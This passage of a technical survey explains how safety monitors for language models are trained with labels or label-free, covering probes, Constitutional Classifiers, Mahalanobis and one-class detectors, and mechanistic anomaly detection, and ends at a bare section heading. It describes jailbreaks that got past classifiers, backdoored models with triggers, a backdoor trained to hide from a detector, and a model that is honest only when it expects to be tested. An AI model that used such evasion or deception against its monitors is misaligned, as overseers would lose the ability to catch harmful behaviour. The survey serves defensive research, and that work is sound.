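# Training safety monitors for language models with and without labels

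## What is a safety monitor, and what counts as a label?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies offer these models as chat assistants and coding tools. A safety monitor is a second program that runs alongside the model. It takes in users' messages, the model's replies, or the numbers the model computes in between. It scores each case for signs of harm and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The operator decides what happens after an alarm. The system may cut off the answer, pass the case to a slower and more accurate monitor, or send it to a person for review.

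Developers train most monitors on labelled examples. A label is a judgement by a person or another model that an individual example is safe or harmful. A smaller body of research tries to train monitors without labels. Labels can also enter a monitor at several points besides its training data, so a comparison of the two approaches needs to be clear about what counts as a label.

### From a message to an alarm

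When a user asks a language model how to purify a toxic compound, the model splits the request into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers. Nobody designed the individual numbers to mean anything, but a small classifier, called a probe, can often use them to recover properties of the text, including whether the request is harmful.

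The simplest probe is linear. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activations over all tokens of a prompt into one vector $z$ and compute

$$s = b + w^{\top} z, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where training has set the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The second formula, the sigmoid, squeezes the score $s$ into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.8 and the request about the toxic compound comes out at 0.91, the monitor raises an alarm.

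Other monitors work on text alone. A second language model scores the exchange, and the threshold and alarm work as before. A probe needs far less computation because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

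### Counting the errors

Take a monitor that has scored 1,000 safe and 200 harmful cases at some fixed threshold (the counts are invented):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe cases | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Harmful cases | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that set off an alarm, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that set off an alarm, here 140 out of 200, or 70%, so the miss rate is 30%. Many papers call the detection rate "recall" and also report "precision", the share of alarms that are correct. Precision here is 140 out of 190, or 74%, but it would be far lower if harmful cases were as rare as they are in ordinary traffic.

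Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. AUROC summarizes the monitor's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random safe one. If the harmful cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the safe cases score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

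A monitor with a good AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the thresholds an operator would use. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, report both measures on Llama 3 8B. A linear probe trained with labels reached an AUROC of 0.972 and detected 90.5% of harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. One of their detectors, fitted to safe examples only, reached an AUROC of 0.937 but detected 45.7% of harmful cases at the same false-alarm rate.

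### The labelled route

Training a probe with labels means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes out near 1 for harmful examples and near 0 for safe ones. The usual measure of failure is binary cross-entropy. For $I$ examples with labels $y^{(i)}$, equal to 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{I} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \left[ y^{(i)} \ln p^{(i)} + (1 - y^{(i)}) \ln (1 - p^{(i)}) \right]$$

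If the probe gives a harmful prompt a score of 0.9, that prompt adds about 0.11 to the sum. If the prompt is safe, the same score adds about 2.3, so confident errors dominate the total and training corrects them first. Every term depends on the label, so without labels there is nothing to minimise. Each label-free method substitutes something else for the label.

Oldfield and colleagues train on WildGuardMix, a public collection with 86,800 labelled training examples. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, also train on labelled examples, but use a small neural network instead of the linear formula. They feed each prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, the only model they tested, keep the final-layer activations of the last token, and train the network to classify them as harmful or benign. On two of their three datasets, precision was about 0.85 and recall 0.81. On the third,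 WildJailbreak, both exceeded 0.98, but they left out the prompts written to hide their intent, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented labelled monitors in commercial use come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and hardly depend on people labelling examples one at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written policy, the "constitution", which lists restricted content (such as purifying restricted chemicals) and permitted content (such as explaining high-school chemistry). A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes requests across these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals, and other programs translate the texts, paraphrase them or insert them into known jailbreaks, prompts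 that get around a model's safety training. Each text is labelled according to the instruction used to generate it.

The classifier for model outputs has to work while the answer is still being generated, so it is trained to predict the label of the whole answer from the part generated so far, with binary cross-entropy applied after every token. Adding texts generated from the permitted half of the policy improved robustness by over 40%, probably because they help define the boundary between permitted and forbidden content.

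In automated tests, the guarded model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Human attackers had tested an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues report that none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that works across most questions in a domain. However, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary from January 2026, reports one such jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first generation.

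The successor system adds a linear probe on the protected model's activations. During development, Cunningham and colleagues took the probe's labels from a teacher, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which gave each exchange a probability of harm. They found that the plain yes-or-no labels from the synthetic texts worked about equally well. A harder problem was that the label covers a whole exchange while the probe scores each token, and many harmful exchanges open harmlessly. Their loss therefore gives more weight to tokens that the probe scores higher, so that training does not penalise a low score on a harmless opening. They also average scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token does not trigger the alarm.

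In the finished system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the two together flagged 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic describes this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are close only if nearly all traffic is harmless, which is likely. Testers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attack attempts.

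### Sources of signal, from most to least informative

A human label carries the most information about harm because a person has judged that specific example. A teacher label is a secondhand judgement from a classifier or from a policy turned into instructions, and it inherits the errors of that source.

A trusted set is a collection that someone assumes to be safe as a whole. It carries a single judgement about all its members and no description of harm. Unlabelled traffic contains harmful cases, but nothing marks them, so a method has to find them through some structure in the data, such as a small group of requests unlike the rest. The last source is targets computed from the data itself. For example, a program can hide a word and train a model to predict it, or compress activations and train a network to restore them. Neither target depends on any notion of harm, so this training can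 reveal something about harm only with an added assumption that connects the targets to harm.

The terms for training with the weaker signals overlap. *Unsupervised* is the broadest, and *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) uses it for methods that learn the structure of unlabelled data. *Self-supervised* methods construct a target from the data, and *Position* (Lao, 2026), a paper on computer vision, treats them as a subset of unsupervised methods. Clustering is unsupervised in the classical sense and has no explicit target of this kind. *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?* (2019) objects to the word "unsupervised" altogether, on the ground that the data provide the supervision in clustering and similar methods.

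A *one-class* detector is trained only on data from one class, here the safe one. It can also be self-supervised. For example, one of the two main detectors of Chen and colleagues learns to reconstruct activations of safe examples and uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score. The term "label-free" covers all of these. It includes methods that use a trusted set, because trusting a set requires a judgement about the collection as a whole but not about individual examples.

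| Family of methods | What training receives | Where labels may still come in |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Examples that a person has marked safe or harmful | Openly, in every example |
| Teacher labels | Examples with a mark from another model or from the instruction that produced them | The written policy; the teacher's own training |
| One-class detectors | A trusted set | Selection of the set; choice of layer and settings |
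| Agreement with itself | Pairs of texts that differ in one claim, and a rule of consistency | Wording of the pairs; which end of the scale means "harmful" |
| The model's own labels | Unmarked examples and the model's verdicts on them | Choice of the prompt that elicits the verdicts |
| Reconstruction | Activations from ordinary text | Choice of the features that count as signs of harm |

### Hidden supervision

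The last column of the table covers hidden supervision, meaning labels that influence a monitor without appearing in its training objective. Building a monitor involves fitting the weights, choosing the settings and placing the threshold, and each step can use labels. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports which labels each step uses for a labelled probe. The probe's weights come from 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, divided into training, validation and test sets. The strength of a penalty on large weights is chosen by validation AUROC, which also requires both labels. The threshold comes from the scores of benign validation prompts alone.

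Suppose a researcher trains a probe without labels at each of 32 layers, measures all 32 on labelled test data, and reports the best. Choosing one layer out of 32 takes only five bits of information from the labels, but the reported result may be well above what an operator without labels would get. The sign of a score can matter even more. Reversing a probe's direction turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, and knowing that it needs reversing takes one bit, which must come from labels or some other source. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls the selection of settings on test labels "label leakage" and finds that it leads to large overestimates of performance. That work studies anomalies in networks of linked records, but the mechanism isn't specific to such data.

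Chen and colleagues are more careful than many about this, and write that they did not tune the choice of layer against the final AUROC. But their trusted set still depends on labels. It holds about 206,000 examples per model, including the safe portions of the benchmarks they test on, which someone had to separate from the rest using labels. An operator who assembles a trusted set from ordinary use would not have that advantage.

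Lao traces supervision further back, to the pre-trained models that a method builds on. He examined 287 papers from a leading computer-vision conference with "unsupervised" in the title and found that from 2020 to 2025 a growing share relied on an outside pre-trained model, whose makers had already decided which data were worth including. He asks authors to state which parts of a pipeline are label-free. The same concern applies to language models, perhaps more strongly. Developers commonly train chat models to refuse harmful requests, using human judgements of harm. If a label-free detector then separates harmful from safe activations in such a model, those judgements probably account for some of the detector's success.

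### Reasons to do without labels

Chen and colleagues argue that labels describe past harms, while new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful behaviour keep arriving. The history of Constitutional Classifiers partly supports this. Attackers got past the first generation by splitting a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, or by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues responded with another classifier trained on labels, which reads the question and answer together, and it roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities. So monitors trained on labels can adapt, but only after somebody has found the attack. A label-free detector might flag a new attack the first time it appears, if it looks unusual.

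Examples may also be scarce, because some harms that worry researchers, such as a model deliberately sabotaging its operator's work, have few recorded cases. A teacher model can write imitations, but it is hard to know how closely they resemble real cases.

When a policy can define the harm, cost seems to us the weakest reason to train a monitor without labels. Human attack data are expensive. The bug bounty run by Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 and yielded 113 reports. But synthetic texts avoid most of that expense, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available data.

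Money does not help with tasks that people cannot judge. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemistry classifiers raised false alarms on 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% of questions from a much harder one, and they suspect that the harder material was too advanced for the classifiers. Human labellers have similar limits. When a model produces a proof or a large program that no available reviewer can follow, there may be no reliable label to collect, which makes a method that needs no labels attractive. Unfortunately, checking whether such a method works would require those same missing labels.

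## How can a monitor be trained on safe examples alone?

A one-class detector can be trained on ordinary conversations alone, and an operator usually has plenty of these even without any recorded cases of harm. The detector fits a statistical description to a trusted set and gives each new case an anomaly score that rises with its distance from that description. The method assumes that harmful cases produce unusual activations and that safe cases mostly do not.

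Building and running such a detector takes four steps:

1. The operator runs each trusted text through the language model and saves the activations at one fixed point, often the last token of the prompt at a chosen layer. Each text becomes one point in a space with a dimension for every number, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B.
2. A program fits a description of the region where these points lie.
3. The operator scores a fresh batch of trusted texts and sets the threshold so that only a tolerable share of them, perhaps 5%, score above it. Reusing the texts from step 2 would put the threshold too low, because the description fits those texts unusually well.
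4. The monitor scores each new prompt in the same way and raises an alarm above the threshold.

The choice of description in step 2 matters most, because each one makes a different assumption about what safe data look like.

### Measuring distance from typical activations

The simplest description consists of the average of the trusted points and their spread. Straight-line distance from the average ignores the spread, and activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

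$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the trusted points and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a trusted mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean in the higher-variance direction, so it scores 3/2 = 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) is only 1.5 units from the mean, but in the lower-variance direction, so it scores 1.5/0.5 = 3. Its score is twice as high because trusted examples rarely lie that far from the mean in that direction.

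The formula also gives high scores to unusual combinations of ordinary values. If both numbers have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then scores about 1.0 and the point (1, −1) about 4.5, although neither coordinate is unusual on its own.

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate for real activations. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if there are fewer trusted examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. One remedy is to keep only the variances and ignore the correlations, which gives the "diagonal" Mahalanobis distance. Another is shrinkage, which makes the estimate stable and invertible by blending it with a simpler matrix, such as a multiple of the identity matrix. A third is to keep only the few directions in which the trusted data vary most, but the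 monitor then cannot detect anything unusual in the other directions.

The Mahalanobis distance treats safe data as a single oval cloud that is densest in the middle. People use a chat assistant for poetry, tax questions and debugging, so a single cloud is a crude description of ordinary traffic.

### Allowing for less regular data

A Gaussian mixture replaces the single cloud with several. It models the density of trusted points as

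$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

where each of the $K$ clouds has its own mean, covariance and share $\pi_k$ of the data. The anomaly score is $-\ln p(x)$. If cooking requests gather around (−5, 0) and programming requests around (5, 0), a single cloud has its mean at (0, 0) and rates that empty spot as the most normal place of all. A mixture of two clouds gives it a high anomaly score. The assumption is that safe data fall into a modest number of compact groups, and the operator has to choose how many. A generous number carries a risk: if a few dozen harmful conversations have slipped into the trusted set, they may get a cloud of their own, and similar harms will then look normal.

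The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the trusted points and does not model their density. It uses a similarity function $k(x, x')$, commonly one that is close to 1 for neighbouring points and falls towards 0 with distance. The anomaly score is

$$a(x) = \rho - \sum_{i} \alpha_i \, k(x_i, x)$$

and a case is anomalous when the score is above zero. Training sets the offset $\rho$ and the weights $\alpha_i$, most of which end up at zero, so that a limited number of trusted examples near the edge define the boundary. The user also fixes a number $\nu$, which caps the share of training examples that may fall outside. This method allows the safe region to have almost any shape, but it assumes that closeness between activations means similarity in the respect that matters. It is also sensitive to how fast the similarity falls with distance. If it falls too fast, every trusted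 example becomes an island and nearly all new traffic looks anomalous. Without harmful examples there is no direct way to find a good value.

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) trains a neural network $\phi$ to move the trusted examples close to a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_{W} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights and the last term keeps them small. The squared distance of a new case from $c$ is its anomaly score. The obvious danger is a network that sends every possible input to $c$, which achieves a perfect training result and detects nothing. The usual precautions are to fix $c$ in advance, away from zero, and to leave out the constant terms that would let the network ignore its input. Deep SVDD assumes that safe examples share some property that harmful ones lack.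 Nothing in the objective favours a property related to harm, and the network may settle on one such as language or length.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input through a narrow middle layer and then restore it. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the input and the output. This method depends on safe activations lying near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and on the network restoring points off that surface badly. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, a simple linear autoencoder keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. It restores (3, 0) perfectly and turns (0, 1.5) into (0, 0), an error of 2.25. But it also restores (40, 0) perfectly, although that point has a Mahalanobis distance of 20. Larger autoencoders can fail in a related way, by learning to restore harmful activations as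 well as safe ones.

### Combining all the layers

It is awkward to choose a layer without harmful examples to compare layers on. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, avoid the choice by scoring every layer and combining the scores. They reason that the activations of ordinary text change gradually from one layer to the next, while an input that diverts the model causes abrupt jumps. Their monitor therefore measures the change between successive layers,

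$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the activations of the last prompt token at layer $\ell$, before the model has generated any of its reply.

The first calculation is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance within each layer. From 200 clean examples, the monitor takes the mean $\mu_{\ell,j}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\ell,j}$ of each number $j$ in $\delta_\ell$, and computes

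$$s_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_j \left( \frac{\delta_{\ell,j} - \mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}} \right)^2}$$

Some layers have larger scores than others as a matter of course. The monitor therefore converts each $s_\ell$ into $z_\ell$, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from that layer's average on the clean examples. In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, a prompt is now a list of 32 numbers. A second Mahalanobis distance combines them:

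$$D = \sqrt{(z - \bar{z})^{\top} P \, (z - \bar{z})}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average list for clean examples and $P$ is the inverse of their covariance matrix after shrinkage. Because $P$ accounts for correlations between layers, $D$ can be high even when no single layer is extreme, if the pattern across layers is unusual, as with the point (1, −1) above.

To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each clean example in turn, refit $P$ on the other 199, and score the one left out. They place the threshold so that 10% of these scores exceed it. The false-alarm rate on new clean inputs was higher, averaging between 12.5% and 15.7% on the four models in the backdoor tests. They attribute this to random variation with only 200 examples. However, all four averages are above 10%, and the procedure as described does not refit the means and standard deviations within each layer. The clean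 examples therefore probably still score slightly too low during calibration, which would make the threshold too low.

### Results by type of threat

Min and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3 8B, Google's Gemma-2 9B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. Their main test concerned backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They combined seven kinds of trigger with two hidden behaviours on each model, which gave 56 cases. Without a defence, nearly all triggered inputs produced the hidden behaviour. With the monitor, an average of 0.9% got through on Qwen2.5 7B, 0.7% on Gemma-2, 4.2% on Llama-3 and 1.3% on Qwen2.5 14B.

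The last two averages each leave out one backdoored model, on which about 77% of triggered inputs got past the monitor. Including them raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. Min and colleagues excluded these models because they showed the hidden behaviour on clean inputs too, which breaks the assumption that a backdoor stays dormant. The exclusion is partly reasonable, since ordinary testing would probably expose such a model. But the failure shows that the detector counts misbehaviour as normal if the model already misbehaves on its calibration examples.

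Using all the layers helped most on Qwen2.5 7B, where a version that read only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2% of triggered inputs. On Gemma-2, the single layer did slightly better than the full method, missing 0.1%. An operator with an unfamiliar model would not know which version would work better. The combined score was also harder to evade. When Min and colleagues trained three backdoors on Llama-3 to lower it, 76.5% of triggered inputs went undetected in the worst case, though only under the heaviest evasion pressure they tried.

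They then tested the monitor on jailbreaks against the original models, which had no backdoors. The control was a set of harmful requests in plain words, with no attempt to get around the model's safety training.

| | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: template role-play jailbreaks | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flagged: jailbreaks with nonsense text | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
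| Flagged: softer role-play jailbreaks | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Flagged: plain harmful requests | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| False alarms on clean prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
| Average AUROC gap to a labelled detector | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The results on plain harmful requests are the most interesting, because these requests have no strange wording for the monitor to detect. On Llama-3 the monitor flagged only 27% of them, about twice its false-alarm rate. On Qwen2.5 14B it flagged 92%, with a false-alarm rate of 22%. More frequent alarms do not explain all of the improvement, since the AUROC on these requests also rose from 0.65 to 0.94. Min and colleagues suggest that larger models represent harmful content more distinctly, but four models are weak evidence for this trend. The clean prompts were also general instructions, so some of the 92% may reflect subject matter,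 and a harmless question about poisons might score high as well.

The labelled detector in the last row, LLMScan, also reads the model's internal workings. Min and colleagues trained it on labelled examples, separately for each model and type of attack, and tested it on further examples of the same type. Its AUROC on the plain requests was at least 0.98 for every model, including Llama-3. So Llama-3's activations do contain the information that a request is harmful, but the distance from normal recovers little of it. But LLMScan runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, while the label-free monitor reuses a single run and adds less than 0.1% to the computing time.

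The third test used prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model has to process, such as an email. When the planted text was a request for an unrelated task, the monitor flagged every case on all four models, in both emails and programming questions. The examples that Min and colleagues print are openly worded as instructions to the assistant, so this seems an easy version of the problem. Planted code was harder to detect in programming questions. The monitor caught 43% of cases on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5 7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5 14B. In one Llama-3 case, the version with planted code scored 3.65 and the clean version 4.24, against a threshold of 5.57.

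For the injection tests, Min and colleagues recalibrated the monitor on clean emails or programming questions, because the general set of instructions did not transfer to either setting. The false alarm rate was still 13% to 19%. An operator would need a new trusted set for each application, and probably another whenever users' habits changed.

Finally, Min and colleagues tested whether the score could pick out wrong answers to questions about popular misconceptions. The AUROC on the three models was 0.57, 0.58 and 0.48, which is close to guessing. A model can evidently give a false answer without departing sharply from its usual processing.

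### An ordinary answer with an unusual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect outputs that look ordinary but come from an unusual process inside the model. Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

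In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In a trusted set of cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. In a new case, the model also predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, but a robber may have replaced it with a fake or tampered with the cameras. Inspecting the output doesn't help, because the predicted pictures are the same as in the trusted cases. The proposal is to find the normal reason why the model predicts a diamond on camera, and then check whether that reason also accounts for the new prediction.

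Formally, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set, $f$ varies around an average $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and some explanation accounts for the variation. For a new input $x^*$, the detector has to determine how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the same explanation accounts for. It should raise an alarm only when the model processes an input abnormally, regardless of how strange the input itself is.

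If this worked, it could help with a model that answers honestly during training because it expects to be tested, then answers dishonestly later. The later answers might look plausible to every human reviewer but would have a different cause. However, the trusted set has to meet a stricter standard than before, because its answers must have been produced in the normal way as well as being acceptable.

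ARC had no satisfactory definition of "explanation" in 2022, and Christiano thought finding explanations for a real model's behaviour might be impossible. Experiments have therefore used statistical measures instead, including the distances described above. Christiano recommended backdoors as a first test, because triggered and clean inputs clearly activate different mechanisms and it is easy to check whether a detector separates them.

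### The quirky models

Backdoors usually produce conspicuous outputs, so they do not test the hardest task, flagging a normal-looking output that the model reached in an unusual way. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a closer test in December 2023. It trained language models to answer questions as accurately as possible when the prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and in those cases Alice and Bob differ only in how the model arrives at it. The detector learns only from Alice's cases and has to flag Bob's.

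Early results on several tasks were very good. The group's progress report, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, also reports that none of its methods based on the model's internal mechanisms consistently beat simpler methods that used only activations.

But every normal prompt in this task contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without it. To correct this flaw, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used the other twelve Alice-like names, twelve Bob-like names and the hardest quarter of the questions. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, one of their two models, the change made detection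 easier on only one task and often made it much harder.

Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors in two settings. In the "online" setting, detectors could use only the trusted set, as they would have to in order to catch a new problem the first time it occurred. In the "offline" setting, they could also use the test cases, without labels. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over tasks.

| Detector | Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
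|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted set | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Local outlier factor | Trusted set | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Quantum entropy | Trusted set and unlabelled test cases | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Quantum entropy rescales the data so that the trusted examples vary equally in all directions. It then measures distance from the trusted mean, giving extra weight to directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted examples. Using the test cases did not help every method. A Gaussian mixture with one Gaussian for the trusted set and one for the test cases reached only 0.78 on Mistral.

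The offline figures may overstate the method's performance for another reason. Bob's cases were common in the test data, so they had a large effect on how the data varied. Harmful cases are rare in most real traffic and would have a much smaller effect.

Performance also varied greatly between tasks. On Llama 3.1, quantum entropy averaged 0.94 across layers for addition but 0.55 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Detectors of all kinds did well on arithmetic with this model and poorly on nearly everything else. Some of the failures may be explained by the fact that Llama had not really learned to answer differently for Bob on three of the tasks. It had learned to do so on the city population and sentiment tasks, yet the best AUROCs there were 0.58 and 0.74, respectively. No detector worked across all tasks and both models, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that such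 methods may suit low-stakes uses but are not ready for high-stakes ones.

Combining detectors did not help much either. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of a detector based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, so all three probably pick up the same differences. Detectors that measured how changes to the activations affect the answer correlated less with these, at 0.60, but a simple combination of the two approaches did not improve results.

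One result does favour the original idea. Detection was about as good when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed. For quantum entropy, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.77 on Llama, and 0.93 and 0.96 on Mistral. So the detectors were responding to something other than the answer, but it is less certain that they were responding to the faulty reasoning. To behave as it does, the model has to identify whether a name belongs to the Bob-like group, and a detector could pick up only that. In a real case of hidden misbehaviour, the prompt may contain no marker like these names.

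### Comparing causes by disturbing the weights

All these detectors depend on activations, and a model can be trained to keep its activations normal while it misbehaves. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead make many copies of the model, each with slightly disturbed weights, and record how well each copy still supports the original answers. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanism, a disturbance that damages one should also damage the other.

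For each case, the method records the loss, a measure of how improbable the model's original answer has become. Suppose that the loss on a trusted example in four disturbed copies is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 (the numbers are invented). A new case with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6 rises and falls in step with it, and the correlation is 1. Another case, with losses of 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, has a correlation of 0. The score of a new case $x$ is the average correlation with all $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

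$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w \big[ \ell(z_i; w), \; \ell(x; w) \big]$$

where $w$ runs over the disturbed weights and $\ell$ is the loss. A low $S(x)$ means that the trusted examples do not explain the answer, so the alarm sounds below the threshold. The disturbances are not purely random. The program takes small noisy steps that keep the loss on trusted data low, and a pull towards the original weights keeps the copies close to the model under test.

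Keenan and colleagues also give a geometric argument for why this should work. A hidden mechanism must leave the model's normal behaviour intact to go unnoticed, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that normal answers hardly use. Disturbances should then affect the mechanism and the normal behaviour separately. Measurements in a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights supported this. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on an approximation that does not strictly hold for neural networks, and nobody has yet checked the geometry in a large model.

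They tested the method on backdoored versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that respond to a trigger with a fixed hostile sentence. They compared it with other methods, including Mahalanobis distance, autoencoder reconstruction, and TED, which tracks how a case's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The figures are AUROCs.

| Backdoored model | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder | TED | Functional attribution |
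|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple trigger | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama, simple trigger | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, trigger depends on the user's profession | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, trained to hide from a Mahalanobis detector | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show the largest gains. When the model has to infer the trigger from a short biography, the standard distances fall to chance, while functional attribution stays near perfect. However, the method scores the model's own answer, and every anomalous answer is the same odd sentence, so some of the separation may come from the unusual output rather than an unusual cause.

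Keenan and colleagues address this with a quirky model that judges additions as true or false. Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. Both characters answer only "True" or "False", and functional attribution told them apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. But this version kept the original names, Alice and Bob, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The method also scored the test cases as a group, using their similarities to one another. The result therefore does not show that functional attribution would succeed on the harder task of Johnston and colleagues. Arithmetic was also the area where the simpler detectors already did well.

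Computing time limits where the method could be used. With 1,000 disturbed copies, it took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based methods took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. On an image model, 250 copies did nearly as well as the full number. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor with a low threshold to select suspicious cases, then functional attribution to confirm them. An attack that leaves the activations looking normal would then have to get past only the activation monitor.

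They also tested trusted sets that were not entirely clean, a likely problem for anyone who assembles one from real use. When they replaced 5% of an image classifier's trusted set with examples containing the trigger the detector was supposed to find, the AUROC of the average-correlation score fell from 0.98 to 0.93. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

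## Which methods of self-supervised anomaly detection carry over to language models?

Most of the detectors described so far measure how unusual a language model's existing activations are. An older line of research, mainly on images, trained a new network on normal data alone. The researchers had no anomalies to train on, so they trained the network on a task whose correct answers a program could compute, such as working out how far a picture had been rotated. They expected the network to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of data than on familiar ones, so that poor performance could serve as an anomaly score.

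Much of this work appeared between 2018 and 2021 and used the same test. Researchers take a dataset sorted into classes, train a detector on one class, and check whether it flags the others. They repeat this for every class and average the AUROCs. The usual dataset, CIFAR-10, has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, so a detector trained on dogs has to flag ships and trucks. A safety monitor has a harder task because safe traffic covers nearly every subject, and harmful requests come up within the same subjects.

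### Unusual form and unusual meaning

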